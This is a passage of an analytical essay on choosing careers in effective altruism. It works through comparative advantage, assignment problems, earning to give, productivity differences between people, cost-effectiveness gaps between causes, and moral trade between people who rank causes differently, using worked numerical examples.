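Yudkowsky's essay *Money* (2009) retells an old puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen, when she could have worked an extra hour and donated enough to hire someone for five hours. Say she earns $100 an hour and the kitchen pays $20. Even if she serves soup twice as fast as the person the kitchen would hire, her volunteering replaces only two of those five hours.

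Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Some people can't sell an extra hour because their employer doesn't want it. If a soup kitchen needs a lawyer, it makes sense for a lawyer to donate a solid block of legal work, though he was scornful of donating a single hour spread over three weeks between other jobs. And if serving soup reminds the lawyer why she does her work, he thought she should keep doing it, but also donate her pay from some of her office hours.

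Tiredness also changes the comparison. A commenter on Econlib (2011), an economics website, supposed that volunteering is half as tiring as a second job. If so, one hour of paid work should be compared with two hours of volunteering. With the wages above, the lawyer still does more good by donating, because an hour's pay buys five hours of help, while her two hours of volunteering are worth two, or four if she is twice as fast. At ordinary speed, she would do more good by volunteering only if serving soup were less than a fifth as tiring as legal work.

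The example assumes the kitchen can hire someone. More generally, whether to give time or money depends on what money can buy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a volunteer for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had trouble applying the argument there. The foundation had very few staff and hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and it valued a rich person's knowledge above their money. Another commenter explained that an expert can improve an article in five minutes, which is too short a job to hire someone for.

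### One post each

A career usually takes up all of a person's working time, and an organisation has a limited number of jobs. 80,000 Hours found that this makes comparative advantage surprisingly hard to apply. In its example, Carlie and Dave can each go into research or outreach, and the numbers are units of impact:

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there are plenty of posts, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Each can take the job where they do more good without considering the other person.

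Now suppose there is one outreach post and one research post, and a second person in either would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, although he is worse at it than at outreach and worse at it than Carlie. 80,000 Hours concludes that Dave has a comparative advantage in research, because he loses only 3 units by doing it instead of outreach, while Carlie would lose 5.

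Ricardo's rule gives the opposite result, which 80,000 Hours doesn't mention. Carlie gives up 7/2 = 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave gives up 4, so she has the comparative advantage in research. The article avoids the contradiction by defining "comparative advantage" as whichever job has the highest impact once people can coordinate. That makes the advice correct but not very informative, because Dave has to work out the best arrangement before he can learn what his comparative advantage is.

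The two rules differ because a country can make slightly more cloth and slightly less wine, whereas a full-time post is all or nothing. Suppose the group needed exactly one unit of research and both people could divide their time freely. Carlie could supply it in half her time and produce 3.5 units of outreach in the other half, which with Dave's 4 makes 7.5. If Dave supplied it, he would need all his time, and the group would get only Carlie's 7 units of outreach. Carlie gives up less outreach than Dave for that unit of research, so the group does better if she supplies it, as long as she can stop there. If the job takes her whole week, giving it to her instead of Dave gains one unit of research and loses three of outreach.

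Economists call this an assignment problem. James Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, sets it out from a paper that Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann published in 1957. Each worker takes one post, each post takes one worker, and the aim is the largest total output. For our pair, Carlie belongs in outreach if

(Carlie's outreach + Dave's research) > (Carlie's research + Dave's outreach).

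Moving each person's outputs to the same side turns this into

(Carlie's outreach − Carlie's research) > (Dave's outreach − Dave's research),

or 5 > 3. Only the differences matter, and the ratios don't appear.

Heckman gives a similar example, in which each firm can employ only one worker. One worker would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, while another would produce 2 and 11. The first worker is nine times as productive at the second firm as at the first, and the other only five and a half times, so the ratios favour sending the first worker to the second firm. But that yields 9 + 2 = 11, while the reverse yields 1 + 11 = 12. If the second firm could employ both, they would produce 20. Heckman concludes that neither absolute nor comparative advantage decides such cases in general, and that the underlying principle is always opportunity cost. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare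 use "matching" for problems where workers and posts are both limited and "sorting" for those where one side is unlimited. Much career advice treats one kind of problem as the other.

### When the jobs depend on each other

Adding the two outputs assumes that research is worth the same however much outreach there is. That would be wrong if the outreach consisted of telling governments about the research, because neither would be useful without the other. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the outputs. Carlie in research and Dave in outreach then produce 2 × 4 = 8, while the arrangement that was better under addition produces 7 × 1 = 7, so the best assignment changes even though their abilities haven't.

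Ricardo's ratios are the right guide here. Carlie should do research if her research times Dave's outreach exceeds his research times her outreach. Dividing both sides by the two outreach figures gives 2/7 > 1/4, which means Carlie produces more research than Dave per unit of outreach given up.

Other ways of combining the outputs give different results. The table uses the same abilities throughout, with *R* for total research and *O* for total outreach. It assumes no limit on the number of posts, and leaves out the case where both do research because that is never the best choice.

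| Impact | Both in outreach | Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | Carlie in research, Dave in outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* + *O* | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| √*R* + √*O* | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| *R* × *O* | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| *R*² + *O*² | 121 | 50 | 20 |

The square roots represent diminishing returns, where each extra unit of the same work adds less than the last. That is enough reason for Dave to move into research, even without a rule assigning one post to each person. The squares represent increasing returns, where it is best to add effort to whatever is already going well, so Dave should join Carlie.

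80,000 Hours tries the same four formulas in an appendix, but the flip doesn't appear there because the appendix rates Dave at 3 in outreach instead of 4. With a 3, he gives up only 3 units of outreach for each unit of research, less than Carlie's 3.5, so the ratios and the differences both put him in research. Multiplying does too, giving 7 × 1 = 7 against 2 × 3 = 6. The conclusion that the example "still works" is true for the appendix's numbers but not for the main article's.

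Nobody choosing a career knows the formula, and few people could say whether Dave is a 3 or a 4. But Carlie and Dave can still ask which mistake would lose them more. If they put Carlie in outreach and the outputs turn out to multiply, they get 7 instead of 8, an eighth less. If they put her in research and the outputs turn out to add, with one post of each kind, they get 6 instead of 8, a quarter less. So if they have no idea whether the outputs add or multiply, they should put Carlie in outreach.

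### Thirty Carlies and thirty Daves

Jobs and donations depend on each other too, since somebody has to pay the people who do the work. In another example from 80,000 Hours, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can either produce 3 units of value in direct work (working on the problem herself) or earn to give and donate $4. Each Dave can either produce 1 unit or donate $2. Every direct worker costs $2.

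If all the Daves earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, they raise $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work. Those Carlies produce 30 units and the Daves produce 30, for a total of 60. So the Daves should earn the money, even though each Carlie can earn twice as much.

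Counting opportunity cost, direct work costs the group less per unit when Carlies do it. When a Carlie moves from earning to direct work, the group loses the $4 she was donating and pays her $2, which is $6 for 3 units, or $2 a unit. When a Dave makes the same move, the group loses $2 in donations and pays him $2, which is $4 for a single unit.

This would change if Carlies could earn much more. Suppose each could donate $20. Six of them would raise $120, enough to pay the other 24 Carlies and all 30 Daves, and the total would be 72 + 30 = 102 units. The break-even donation is $10, where a unit costs $4 whether a Carlie or a Dave produces it. Below $10, the Carlies are worth more in direct work, even though a Carlie who could donate $9 would give 4.5 times as much as a Dave.

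80,000 Hours often hears from people who think they should earn to give because they could earn a lot. It replies that they have to compare themselves with others who might do either job. Some people in direct work could donate more than $500,000 a year if they earned to give instead, so even someone who could give that much may be more useful in direct work. By the same reasoning, a person with a modest salary may be right to earn to give if they would be a poor researcher.

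In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, the article's main author, and a man called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it and others like it. They thought Todd would be better at running it and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. If Matt had not been part of the decision, Todd might have done more good by earning. Comparative advantage was easy to apply here because the two knew each other and were comparing the same two jobs, but they also considered which job they would enjoy and how it would affect their later careers.

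### Conditions

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which a person should depart from the job that looks best when they ignore everyone else:

1. The roles have diminishing returns, or they are complementary, which means that each makes the other more valuable.
2. Other people respond to what this person chooses.
3. The skills people have don't match the skills the group needs.

The first matters because, with unlimited posts and outputs that simply add, Dave stays in outreach. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* has a similar example from the campaign against factory farming. If researchers working on meat replacements are scarce, an experienced activist who is also a biologist should go into that research and leave advocacy to someone less experienced. If there were too many such researchers and too few activists, the biologist should go into advocacy as well. To decide who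 should do what, we therefore need to know how much more of each kind of work is needed, as well as how people's abilities compare.

The third condition is easiest to see in a larger group. Suppose a community needs half its members in research and half in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. If half are best at each, everyone can do what they're best at. If 70% are best at research, some of the extra 20% should probably go into operations, ideally those who would lose least by switching. Members who compare themselves with the general public will miss this. Someone may be more analytical than almost anyone they meet at work and still be about average in a community full of philosophers and programmers.

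People with identical skills may also need to coordinate. Suppose Carlie and Dave could each produce 2 in research or 7 in outreach, and there is one post of each kind. They would produce 9 in total if they split up, but only 7 if they both chose outreach. Neither has a comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense, so it doesn't matter which of them does outreach.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. People have to find out what is needed, be willing to act on it and roughly agree about what is worth doing. 80,000 Hours thinks the effective altruism community meets this condition to some degree, though that is an impression more than a measurement. Work on superintelligence often fails the test of agreement. If Carlie believes that capabilities research saves lives and Dave believes that it endangers everyone, they can't add up their outputs and look for the largest total, because one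 of them would enter the research with a minus sign. (They might still gain by swapping causes, which needs a different argument.)

All three conditions also take people's abilities as fixed. Effective Altruism Concepts warns that concentrating on current skills can encourage a "fixed mindset", the belief that abilities can't change much. But Ricardo considered what would happen if England found a better way to make wine, and concluded that a large enough improvement might lead the two countries to swap, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. If Dave could raise his research from 1 to 5 with a year's training, he and Carlie would produce 12 a year instead of 8, and he would make up for the year spent training within the following year.

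### Why trade needs no planner

Ricardo's merchants compare prices and never calculate an opportunity cost. In his illustration, a quantity of cloth costs £45 in England and £50 in Portugal, and a quantity of wine costs £50 in England and £45 in Portugal. A merchant can make £5 by buying cloth in England and selling it in Portugal, or by buying wine in Portugal and selling it in England, without needing to know how many men made either product. "Every transaction in commerce is an independent transaction", Ricardo wrote. If a new method lowers the price of English wine to £45, merchants stop importing Portuguese wine because they no longer profit from it, and nobody has to work out what the two countries should produce.

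Prices could do the same for Carlie and Dave. Suppose the outreach post carried a charge of 4 units of impact and the research post were free. Carlie would have 7 − 4 = 3 in outreach and 2 in research, so she would choose outreach. Dave would have 4 − 4 = 0 in outreach and 1 in research, so he would choose research. They would reach the best arrangement without having met. Any charge between 3 and 5 has this effect. Below 3 they both want outreach, and above 5 they both want research.

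Heckman's notes prove that in an assignment problem of this kind, some set of wages and profits always supports the best arrangement. An employer has to know the wages and what each worker would produce for it, but not what they would produce elsewhere.

The lower limit of 3 is what the group loses when Dave gives up outreach for research because Carlie has taken the outreach post. Carlie produces 7 units there, but she should credit herself with only 4, because the two produce 8 together and Dave would have produced 4 in outreach without her. This is replaceability again, and a price would have made her take account of it without asking who would replace her.

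Comparative advantage doesn't require prices, or even trade. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, by the LessWrong writer John Wentworth, describes a dictator who owns all the banana farms and building firms on a group of islands that nobody will trade with. To get as much built as possible while feeding the builders, he should still order the people with the greatest comparative advantage in growing bananas to grow them. He doesn't need a market because he can decide for everybody. An organisation can do something similar on a small scale, and 80,000 Hours says it divides its own staff between research and coaching this way.

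A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that "find your comparative advantage" is much use as advice when there are more than two goods. Wentworth answered with a more general rule. Each good has a price that reflects what the whole system would have to give up to get one more of it, and each person produces whatever is worth most at those prices. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3, someone who could produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana in the same time should produce oranges, because 2 is more than 1 or 0.75.

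In this version, people don't have to compare themselves with anyone else, because prices already reflect the comparison. But Wentworth assumes that people can divide their time and resources finely and that a good doesn't get easier to produce as more of it is made. Both assumptions can fail for careers. The rule also requires the right prices, which is the hardest condition for altruistic work to meet.

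People buy wine because they want to drink it, so a merchant can learn something from its price about how much they want it. The people who would benefit from a safer AI system in 2040 aren't bidding for anyone's time now, and many haven't been born. Donors, governments and companies decide what those people get, and may know little about what they need. Salaries are therefore a poor guide to the social value of work. An AI company pays well for skills that bring in customers, and it doesn't lower the pay for work that puts other people at risk. As 80,000 Hours points out, if pay matched social value, an altruist could simply take the job with the highest salary.

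### When nobody coordinates

Suppose Dave will take the outreach post whatever Carlie does. If Carlie also does outreach, she adds nothing to Dave's 4, even though the ideal plan put her there. In research she adds 2, for a total of 6. That is less than the 8 they could have had, but it is the best she can do, so she should go into research.

Carlie often won't know which job Dave will take. Suppose he takes outreach with probability *q* and research otherwise, and that a second person in either job still adds nothing. Carlie then adds 7 × (1 − *q*) on average by choosing outreach and 2 × *q* by choosing research. The two are equal when *q* is 7/9, so she should choose research only if she is more than about 78% sure that Dave will take outreach. When someone would add much more in one job than in another, it can be worth choosing that job even if somebody else will probably take it too.

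Applying for a job is also different from taking it. If Carlie and Dave both apply for the outreach post, the employer can hire Carlie, and Dave can then go into research. A good hiring process might produce the best arrangement even if neither applicant knows about the other, which is one reason to let employers make some of these comparisons. This won't always work, because an employer who wants the best outreach team has little reason to care whether the person it hires would have been invaluable in research.

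With more people, the comparison soon becomes unmanageable. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Ben will take job 2 if Ann takes job 1, but Chloe will take job 1 if Ann takes job 2. Ann has to compare what all three would do in each case, including whatever Chloe would do in the first and Ben in the second, though she may not know that either of them exists.

80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with what it calls single-player advantage, the job in which a person would have the greatest impact if coordination were impossible. That impact is roughly the role's marginal impact multiplied by the person's fit for it. Evidence about comparative advantage can then move jobs up or down the ranking, with better evidence counting for more. Despite the name, a person still has to allow for what others are doing and are likely to do, but can't expect them to move aside or fill a gap in response.

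Yudkowsky's argument to Baez was a calculation of this kind, and it didn't require Baez to coordinate with anyone. Baez couldn't use coordination to defend his choice either, since his decision not to work on Friendly AI wouldn't lead any environmentalist to take it up.

How our mathematician should choose her work depends on the size of the group. In a field of 1,100 people, her decision hardly changes how much the next researcher or fundraiser would add, so she can treat those values as given and choose the work in which she would add most. In a team of five, taking one job may leave another undone. If she is the best theorist on the team and also the only person who could manage it, she and her colleagues should write down what each of them would produce in each role and compare the team's total for each way of assigning the roles.

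## Should people do what they are best at even if they rank another problem higher?

A team can divide its work by comparative advantage if its members agree on what each result is worth. The choice is harder for someone who would do her best work on a problem she considers less important. Suppose our mathematician thinks superintelligence matters most but would be much better at modelling epidemics. She could follow her ranking, as Yudkowsky seemed to recommend in 2009, or her abilities, as Denise Melchin recommended in *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018).

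### "What you need to do"

On a panel at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, Yudkowsky said he might have become a science fiction author, but had to remind himself that what matters is what needs doing, even if it isn't the most fun or what a person has talent for. The LessWrong user komponisto wrote down the remark, and a live report in The New Atlantis confirms its gist. Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing, told the same audience that he had wanted to be a great pianist until he realised that the world had plenty of them. Unlike de Grey's reason, Yudkowsky's doesn't depend on whether enough other people are already doing the work he passed up.

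In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a thread that opened in November 2009, komponisto asked Yudkowsky whether intelligent people now had only two legitimate occupations: working directly on the Singularity, or making as much money as possible on Wall Street and donating all but their minimal living expenses. The investor Peter Thiel had wished that everybody working on string theory would switch to AI or ageing, and komponisto had heard nobody disagree. komponisto also asked how artists like Michelangelo and Beethoven would fit in.

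John_Maxwell, another user, would have given up perhaps all art, because a humanity that spread through the galaxy would have more than enough time for it later. Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, who had moderated the panel, wrote that people are allowed to do a lot, but that only one thing can be optimal. When komponisto answered that a function can reach its maximum at more than one point, Vassar agreed and added that the best activity varies considerably with a person's personality and situation. This second point matters more, because it means that nobody can work out what a person should do from the world's needs alone.

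Yudkowsky answered yes in a recording that December, "with a number of little details added". In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he called the present "crunch time" for the human species, like the hour before a final exam. He imagined a child in a good future asking what people did when everything was at stake. When somebody says they were making art to inspire people to fight global warming, the child asks what global warming was.

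Yudkowsky thought that a banker who earns $500,000 a year and keeps $50,000 might do better to keep $100,000, because more people would then follow the example. The banker would donate $400,000 instead of $450,000, so total donations would rise if the change increased the number of such donors by more than an eighth. He also admitted that very few people can live as if it were always crunch time, and that he wasn't one of them. He held doors open for old ladies because he stopped working properly if he was an altruist only in theory.

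Another questioner asked how readers could help to save the human race, and Yudkowsky began, "Find whatever you're best at". He said people who were best at inventing the mathematics of AI should work for the Singularity Institute, and people who were best at investment banking should stay in banking and donate to the institute. He was less hostile to talent here than in his remark on the panel. He thought people should choose jobs by talent and send the proceeds where they are most needed. He objected only to people who claim that what they enjoy is also what civilisation needs most.

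This works only if somebody will pay for the talent and the money can buy what the cause lacks. Epidemic modellers earn modest salaries, and AI safety may soon have more money than it can easily spend. Yudkowsky himself expected that if Friendly AI became fashionable, billions of dollars in funding would mostly produce noise.

### Who could do the work?

A user who has since deleted their account doubted that most people, themselves included, could contribute to a subject as hard as AGI, and asked whether those of more modest talents could do anything except donate. Vassar answered with estimates:

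| What they could do | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Donate without serious consequences for their way of life | 60% |
| Donate more than a quarter of their income on the same terms | 20% |
| Identify the best broad category of causes | 10% |
| Identify the very best cause without a lot of luck | 1% |
| Do the core research, or recognise somebody who could | almost nobody |

He thought that most of the 1% could join the affluent 20% if they worked hard, that a similar number could help by raising funds and making contacts, and that slightly fewer could be useful volunteers if they committed seriously. Having more people in these easier jobs would also make it easier to find the rare people who could do the research.

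Vassar gave no evidence for his percentages, and he ran an organisation that needed donations. But even if the 1% is a hundred times too high, the true figure would be about 30,000 Americans, far more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

One commenter rejected the last row, arguing that because there was no field yet, a good mathematician who understood the problem and avoided the standard misunderstandings could contribute as well as anyone. The commenter wrote that working out how Friendly AI related to an existing science required only expertise in that science and a grasp of the problem, and that a dozen such steps would give others a useful curriculum. Vassar replied that the institute had some experience with this and invited the commenter to visit.

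The commenter made the stronger case. Yudkowsky expected that saving humanity would depend on "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", so hardly anybody could take part directly. Instead, companies with thousands of employees build the leading systems, and many kinds of people can affect how they turn out. The argument is less encouraging for our mathematician in 2026, though, because it assumed that the field didn't exist yet. She would now have to learn what other researchers have already tried.

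### Two ratios

Suppose a unit of work on problem A does ten times as much good as a unit of work on problem B. Someone who is five times as productive in B as in A should choose A, because she can do 10 units of good there in the time it takes to do 5 in B. If she were fifteen times as productive in B, she could do 15 units there in the same time, so she should choose B. A person should work on the problem she ranks lower only if her productivity advantage there is greater than the ratio of the good a unit of work does on each problem.

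Her productivity in A must be measured in the job there that suits her best. A person who would be hopeless at alignment research may be a good manager, lawyer or fundraiser for people who do it, so being bad at research isn't enough reason for her to leave the problem. She may also be able to earn to give. If the woman who is fifteen times as productive in B could instead earn enough to pay two people to work on A, each as productive there as she would be, her donations would do 20 units of good.

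Yudkowsky's remark therefore suits people who see a large difference in importance between the problems but would be about equally good at working on either, and Melchin's advice suits people in the opposite position. To tell which position is more common, we need a rough idea of how large these two differences usually are.

### How much do people differ?

The evidence about people comes mainly from *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd. They looked at the share of total output that comes from the best performers. In jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% produce 3 to 3.7% of the total, so they are at most about four times as productive as the average worker. At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that about 1% of founders in a sample from Y Combinator, a company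 that funds start-ups, hold 80% of the equity. On average, each of them holds about 400 times as much as a founder in the other 99%.

Differences in success can be much larger than differences in ability. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. A commenter on the review thought that such an author and their marketing team are probably only a little more talented than their rivals, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another pointed out that if a funder supports a good researcher instead of the best one, the work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher will end up using that work anyway.

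Even without such markets, a modest difference in reliability can make one person much more productive than another, for example when a task has many steps that all have to go right. With ten steps, a person who gets each one right 95% of the time succeeds in 60% of attempts, while a person who gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds in 11%, so the first is more than five times as productive.

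Luck can have the same effect. A lottery produces enormous differences between people who all had the same chance beforehand. But nobody can plan a career around luck, so a person choosing a career needs to know how well performance can be predicted. The evidence is clearest in science, where past citations predict future citations and awards, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. There is also some evidence from business. A commenter cited a Canadian service that rates inventions, where 55% of those with the highest rating succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest.

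Daniel and Todd ended up a little less confident that very large predictable differences are common, though they still think them likely in complex work whose results can spread widely. 80,000 Hours suggests that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. To see what this requires, we can assume that output follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very productive people and often fits such data. The table gives a person's output as a multiple of the median in three imaginary fields. In the last, half of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) is unpredictable luck, so its figures are for expected output.

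| Percentile | Top 1% produce 4% | Top 1% produce 17% | Top 1% produce 17%, half luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 95th | 2.6 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| 99th | 3.8 | 24 | 9.5 |

Moving from the 80th percentile to the 95th adds about 60% to output in the first field, triples it in the second and roughly doubles it in the third. 80,000 Hours' claim is therefore plausible for some research, but not for most jobs.

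If the problem ratio is ten, someone who would be average in A has to be above the 95th percentile in B to make up for it, even in the field with large differences and even if none of the variation is luck. If half of the variation is luck, the 99th percentile isn't quite enough. In a field like the first, no realistic level of talent is enough.

But the ratio also depends on how bad she would be at A. In the field where the 95th percentile is 9.5 times the median, the median is 9.5 times the 5th percentile. Somebody who is average in B and at the 5th percentile in A has almost the same advantage in B as somebody who is at the 95th percentile in B and average in A. For a person who can't do the work in A at all, the ratio has no limit. People may more often have good reason to work on the problem they rank second because they would be nearly useless on the first than because they are brilliant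 at the second.

Our mathematician can predict how well she would do in mathematics much better than in alignment research, because she has decades of evidence about her mathematics and none about her alignment work. Without that evidence, she should assume she would be closer to the middle of the alignment field than she hopes or fears.

### How much do problems differ?

If superintelligence were a million times as important as epidemics at the margin, none of the figures in that table would matter. Tomasik (2014) argues in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* that gaps this large are mostly illusions. He suspects that the expected cost-effectiveness of many charities differs by at most a factor of about 10 to 100, and that of charities in the same field by a factor of less than about five. He adds that some charities probably do harm.

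One of his reasons is indirect effects, like those that narrowed the gap between climate change and AI risk. Suppose one project does 1,000 units of direct good and another does 1, and each also does about 100 units of indirect good. The totals are 1,100 and 101, so the ratio between the projects falls from 1,000 to about 11. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* concludes from indirect effects that having different people pursue different activities is more valuable than it first seemed.

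This depends on adding the indirect good to the direct good. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, multiplies them instead. If two projects do 1,000 units and 1 unit of direct good, and indirect effects triple both, the totals are 3,000 and 3, and the ratio is still 1,000. The reply mistakenly derives its result from the linearity of expectations. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated, and projects with large direct effects may have unusually large or small indirect ones. Even so, Tomasik's conclusion doesn't follow, because indirect effects may still multiply direct ones.

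Tomasik's factor of five within a field is also hard to reconcile with some measurements. Ord (2013) reports in *The moral imperative toward cost-effectiveness in global health* that the least effective intervention against HIV and AIDS achieves less than 0.1% of what the most effective one does for the same money. Tomasik is estimating total effects, including indirect ones, so both could be right. Still, a more than thousandfold difference within one disease means someone may do more good by finding the best project on her second-choice problem than by taking an ordinary project on her first.

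Measurement errors exaggerate such gaps, since the project at the top of a list is often there partly because somebody overestimated it. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* finds very large differences in global health data, but explains that estimation error makes them look larger than they are. GiveWell (2011) recommends adjusting rough estimates towards what you would have expected without them, and adjusting the roughest ones most.

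Suppose our mathematician starts out thinking that two problems typically differ in importance by a factor of about ten, in either direction. She then reads an estimate that superintelligence is 1,000 times as important as epidemics, and estimates of this kind are typically wrong by a factor of ten. Because the two uncertainties are equally large, the adjusted ratio is halfway between 1 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, or about 32. If she had expected problems to differ by a factor of only three, it would be less than 4. The answer depends largely on what she believed beforehand, which may be why people who read the same estimates still disagree about them.

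Gaps between problems also shrink when people act on them. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Variation in cost-effectiveness* explains that if donors always gave where their money did the most good, diminishing returns would make charities increasingly similar in cost-effectiveness. The same is true of workers. Under the logarithmic model, the growth that McAleese found in AI safety between 2022 and 2025 would have cut a tenfold gap to less than fourfold if nothing else had changed.

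None of this shows that the ratio between superintelligence and epidemics is small. But someone who puts it at 10 or 30 can reasonably choose based on her own abilities, at least if she is much better suited to one than the other. Someone who still puts it at 10,000 after making these adjustments should work on superintelligence unless she can do almost nothing useful there.

### Swapping causes

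In the cases so far, a person who works on her second choice accepts less progress on the problem she cares about most. Melchin noticed that two people can sometimes avoid this loss by swapping problems.

In her example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but considers animal suffering the most important problem and isn't much convinced by the arguments about AGI. Bettina is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals, and has come to think AI vastly more important. If each works on her own first choice, Allison retrains as an animal campaigner while Bettina looks for a post in AI. With invented numbers for how much each could achieve, the results are:

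| | Progress for animals | Progress on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on her own first choice | 3 (Allison) | 3 (Bettina) |
| They swap | 10 (Bettina) | 10 (Allison) |

After the swap, Allison sees 10 units of progress for animals instead of 3, though she makes none of it herself. Bettina sees 10 on AI safety instead of 3. They don't need to agree about which problem matters more, or estimate how much more it matters.

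Ord (2015) describes a wider class of such deals, called moral trade, which are possible because the parties have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants less animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

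Allison and Bettina may disagree about facts as much as values, since Allison doubts the danger from AGI. Ord thinks trade can work in either case, just as people trade shares because they disagree about future prices. But if the disagreement is about facts, they should compare their evidence before rearranging their careers, because one of them may change her mind.

The swap gets harder if one of them is better at both jobs. Suppose Allison could achieve 10 on AI or 6 for animals, and Bettina 2 on AI or 4 for animals. Allison still has the comparative advantage in AI, but swapping would reduce progress for animals from 6 to 4, so she would refuse. If she split her time equally between the two problems while Bettina worked full time for animals, they would achieve 7 for animals and 5 on AI. Both would be better off than without swapping, when they would achieve 6 and 2. If neither job can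 be part-time, Bettina could make up the difference by donating to an animal charity, which Ord calls a side payment.

Even people who oppose each other can sometimes trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would cancel out, so both give to Oxfam instead. Somebody who wants to build superintelligence sooner and somebody who wants to stop it could likewise agree to work on malaria instead.

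Ord considers a case where each side thinks its own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each side then values the two opposing gifts as much as a single $500 gift to its own campaign. The deal would instead send $2,000 to Oxfam, so each side should accept it if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to its own campaign. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who thinks superintelligence is ten times as important as malaria should refuse to change careers. The company would also probably replace the employee who left, but the campaign might not find another campaigner.

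### Would the other person keep the deal?

One of the two main objections Melchin had heard was that people wouldn't be motivated enough to excel in a job unless they thought it was the best they could do by their own values. She answered that many effective altruists have changed cause at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible. She wasn't very motivated to work on animal suffering, but thought that watching videos of factory farms would probably change that. She also suspected that motivation was rarely people's real reason, since otherwise more of them would be trying to become more motivated.

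In the first example, Allison could lose more than half of her productivity to boredom and still achieve more on AI than Bettina would. If she were only one and a half times as good at it as Bettina, losing a third would cancel her advantage. Low motivation may also do more damage in research than the lost hours alone. An AI safety researcher who doubts the danger may choose questions that lead to easy publications, and others would take a long time to notice.

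Melchin took the other objection, "people just don't do that", more seriously. She thought the community might be stuck in an arrangement where nobody works on another person's cause because nobody else does. The example of Allison and Bettina shows why. Animals get 13 units if Bettina moves to animal work and Allison stays in it, 10 if both move, 3 if neither does, and none if only Allison moves. Whatever Bettina does, animals get 3 more if Allison stays. Likewise, AI gets 3 more if Bettina stays, whatever Allison does. So both stay, and each cause gets 3 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

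Factual trust, one of two kinds that Ord says such a deal requires, is confidence that the other person is doing what they promised. It is fairly easy to establish with jobs, because Allison can see where Bettina works, though not how hard she works. If either can withdraw when the other stops, both have a reason to continue. But neither can quickly undo several years spent in the wrong field, so whoever moves first takes a large risk.

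Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Ord considers the need for it a big problem for moral trade, and it is probably worse for careers. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and might well have gone into AI anyway, for the pay or the interesting work. Bettina would then have given up her own cause for nothing. People might also understate their interest in a cause to get a better deal.

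Contracts help with the first kind of trust but not with the second. Courts don't force actors to make the films they signed up for, as Ord notes, but actors who break their contracts risk losing money. Allison and Bettina could each deposit a sum that they would lose by leaving early. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism (the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong), a person who faced no such penalty and had no reputation to protect should break the deal once the other side had delivered. That is awkward for effective altruism, where many people are sympathetic to consequentialism.

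Moral trade has worked on a large scale when the commitment was short. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of voters look for people in other states to swap votes with. In 2000, a Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. They had to trust each other only until both had voted, whereas a career swap may last for decades.

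Melchin accepted that direct swaps would probably be impractical in most cases. She preferred a norm of admiring people who work outside their favourite cause, and she encouraged those already doing this to say so publicly. Under such a norm, people don't need to find a partner, but it is much harder for them to see what they get in return. If our mathematician goes into epidemics, she has to hope that a machine learning researcher who cares most about epidemics is going into AI safety, and would not have done so otherwise. There may be few such researchers because, as Melchin acknowledged, people's skills and values tend to go together.

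Melchin also suggested finding a donor to compensate the cause that a person leaves. Our mathematician could be that donor herself. If she is five times as productive on epidemics as on superintelligence, and superintelligence is ten times as important, she does 5 units of good instead of 10 by choosing epidemics. She could make up the difference by paying for half the time of somebody as productive on superintelligence as she would have been. If a full-time researcher costs $200,000 a year, she would have to pay $100,000 a year, which is more than most mathematicians who model epidemics could afford to give.

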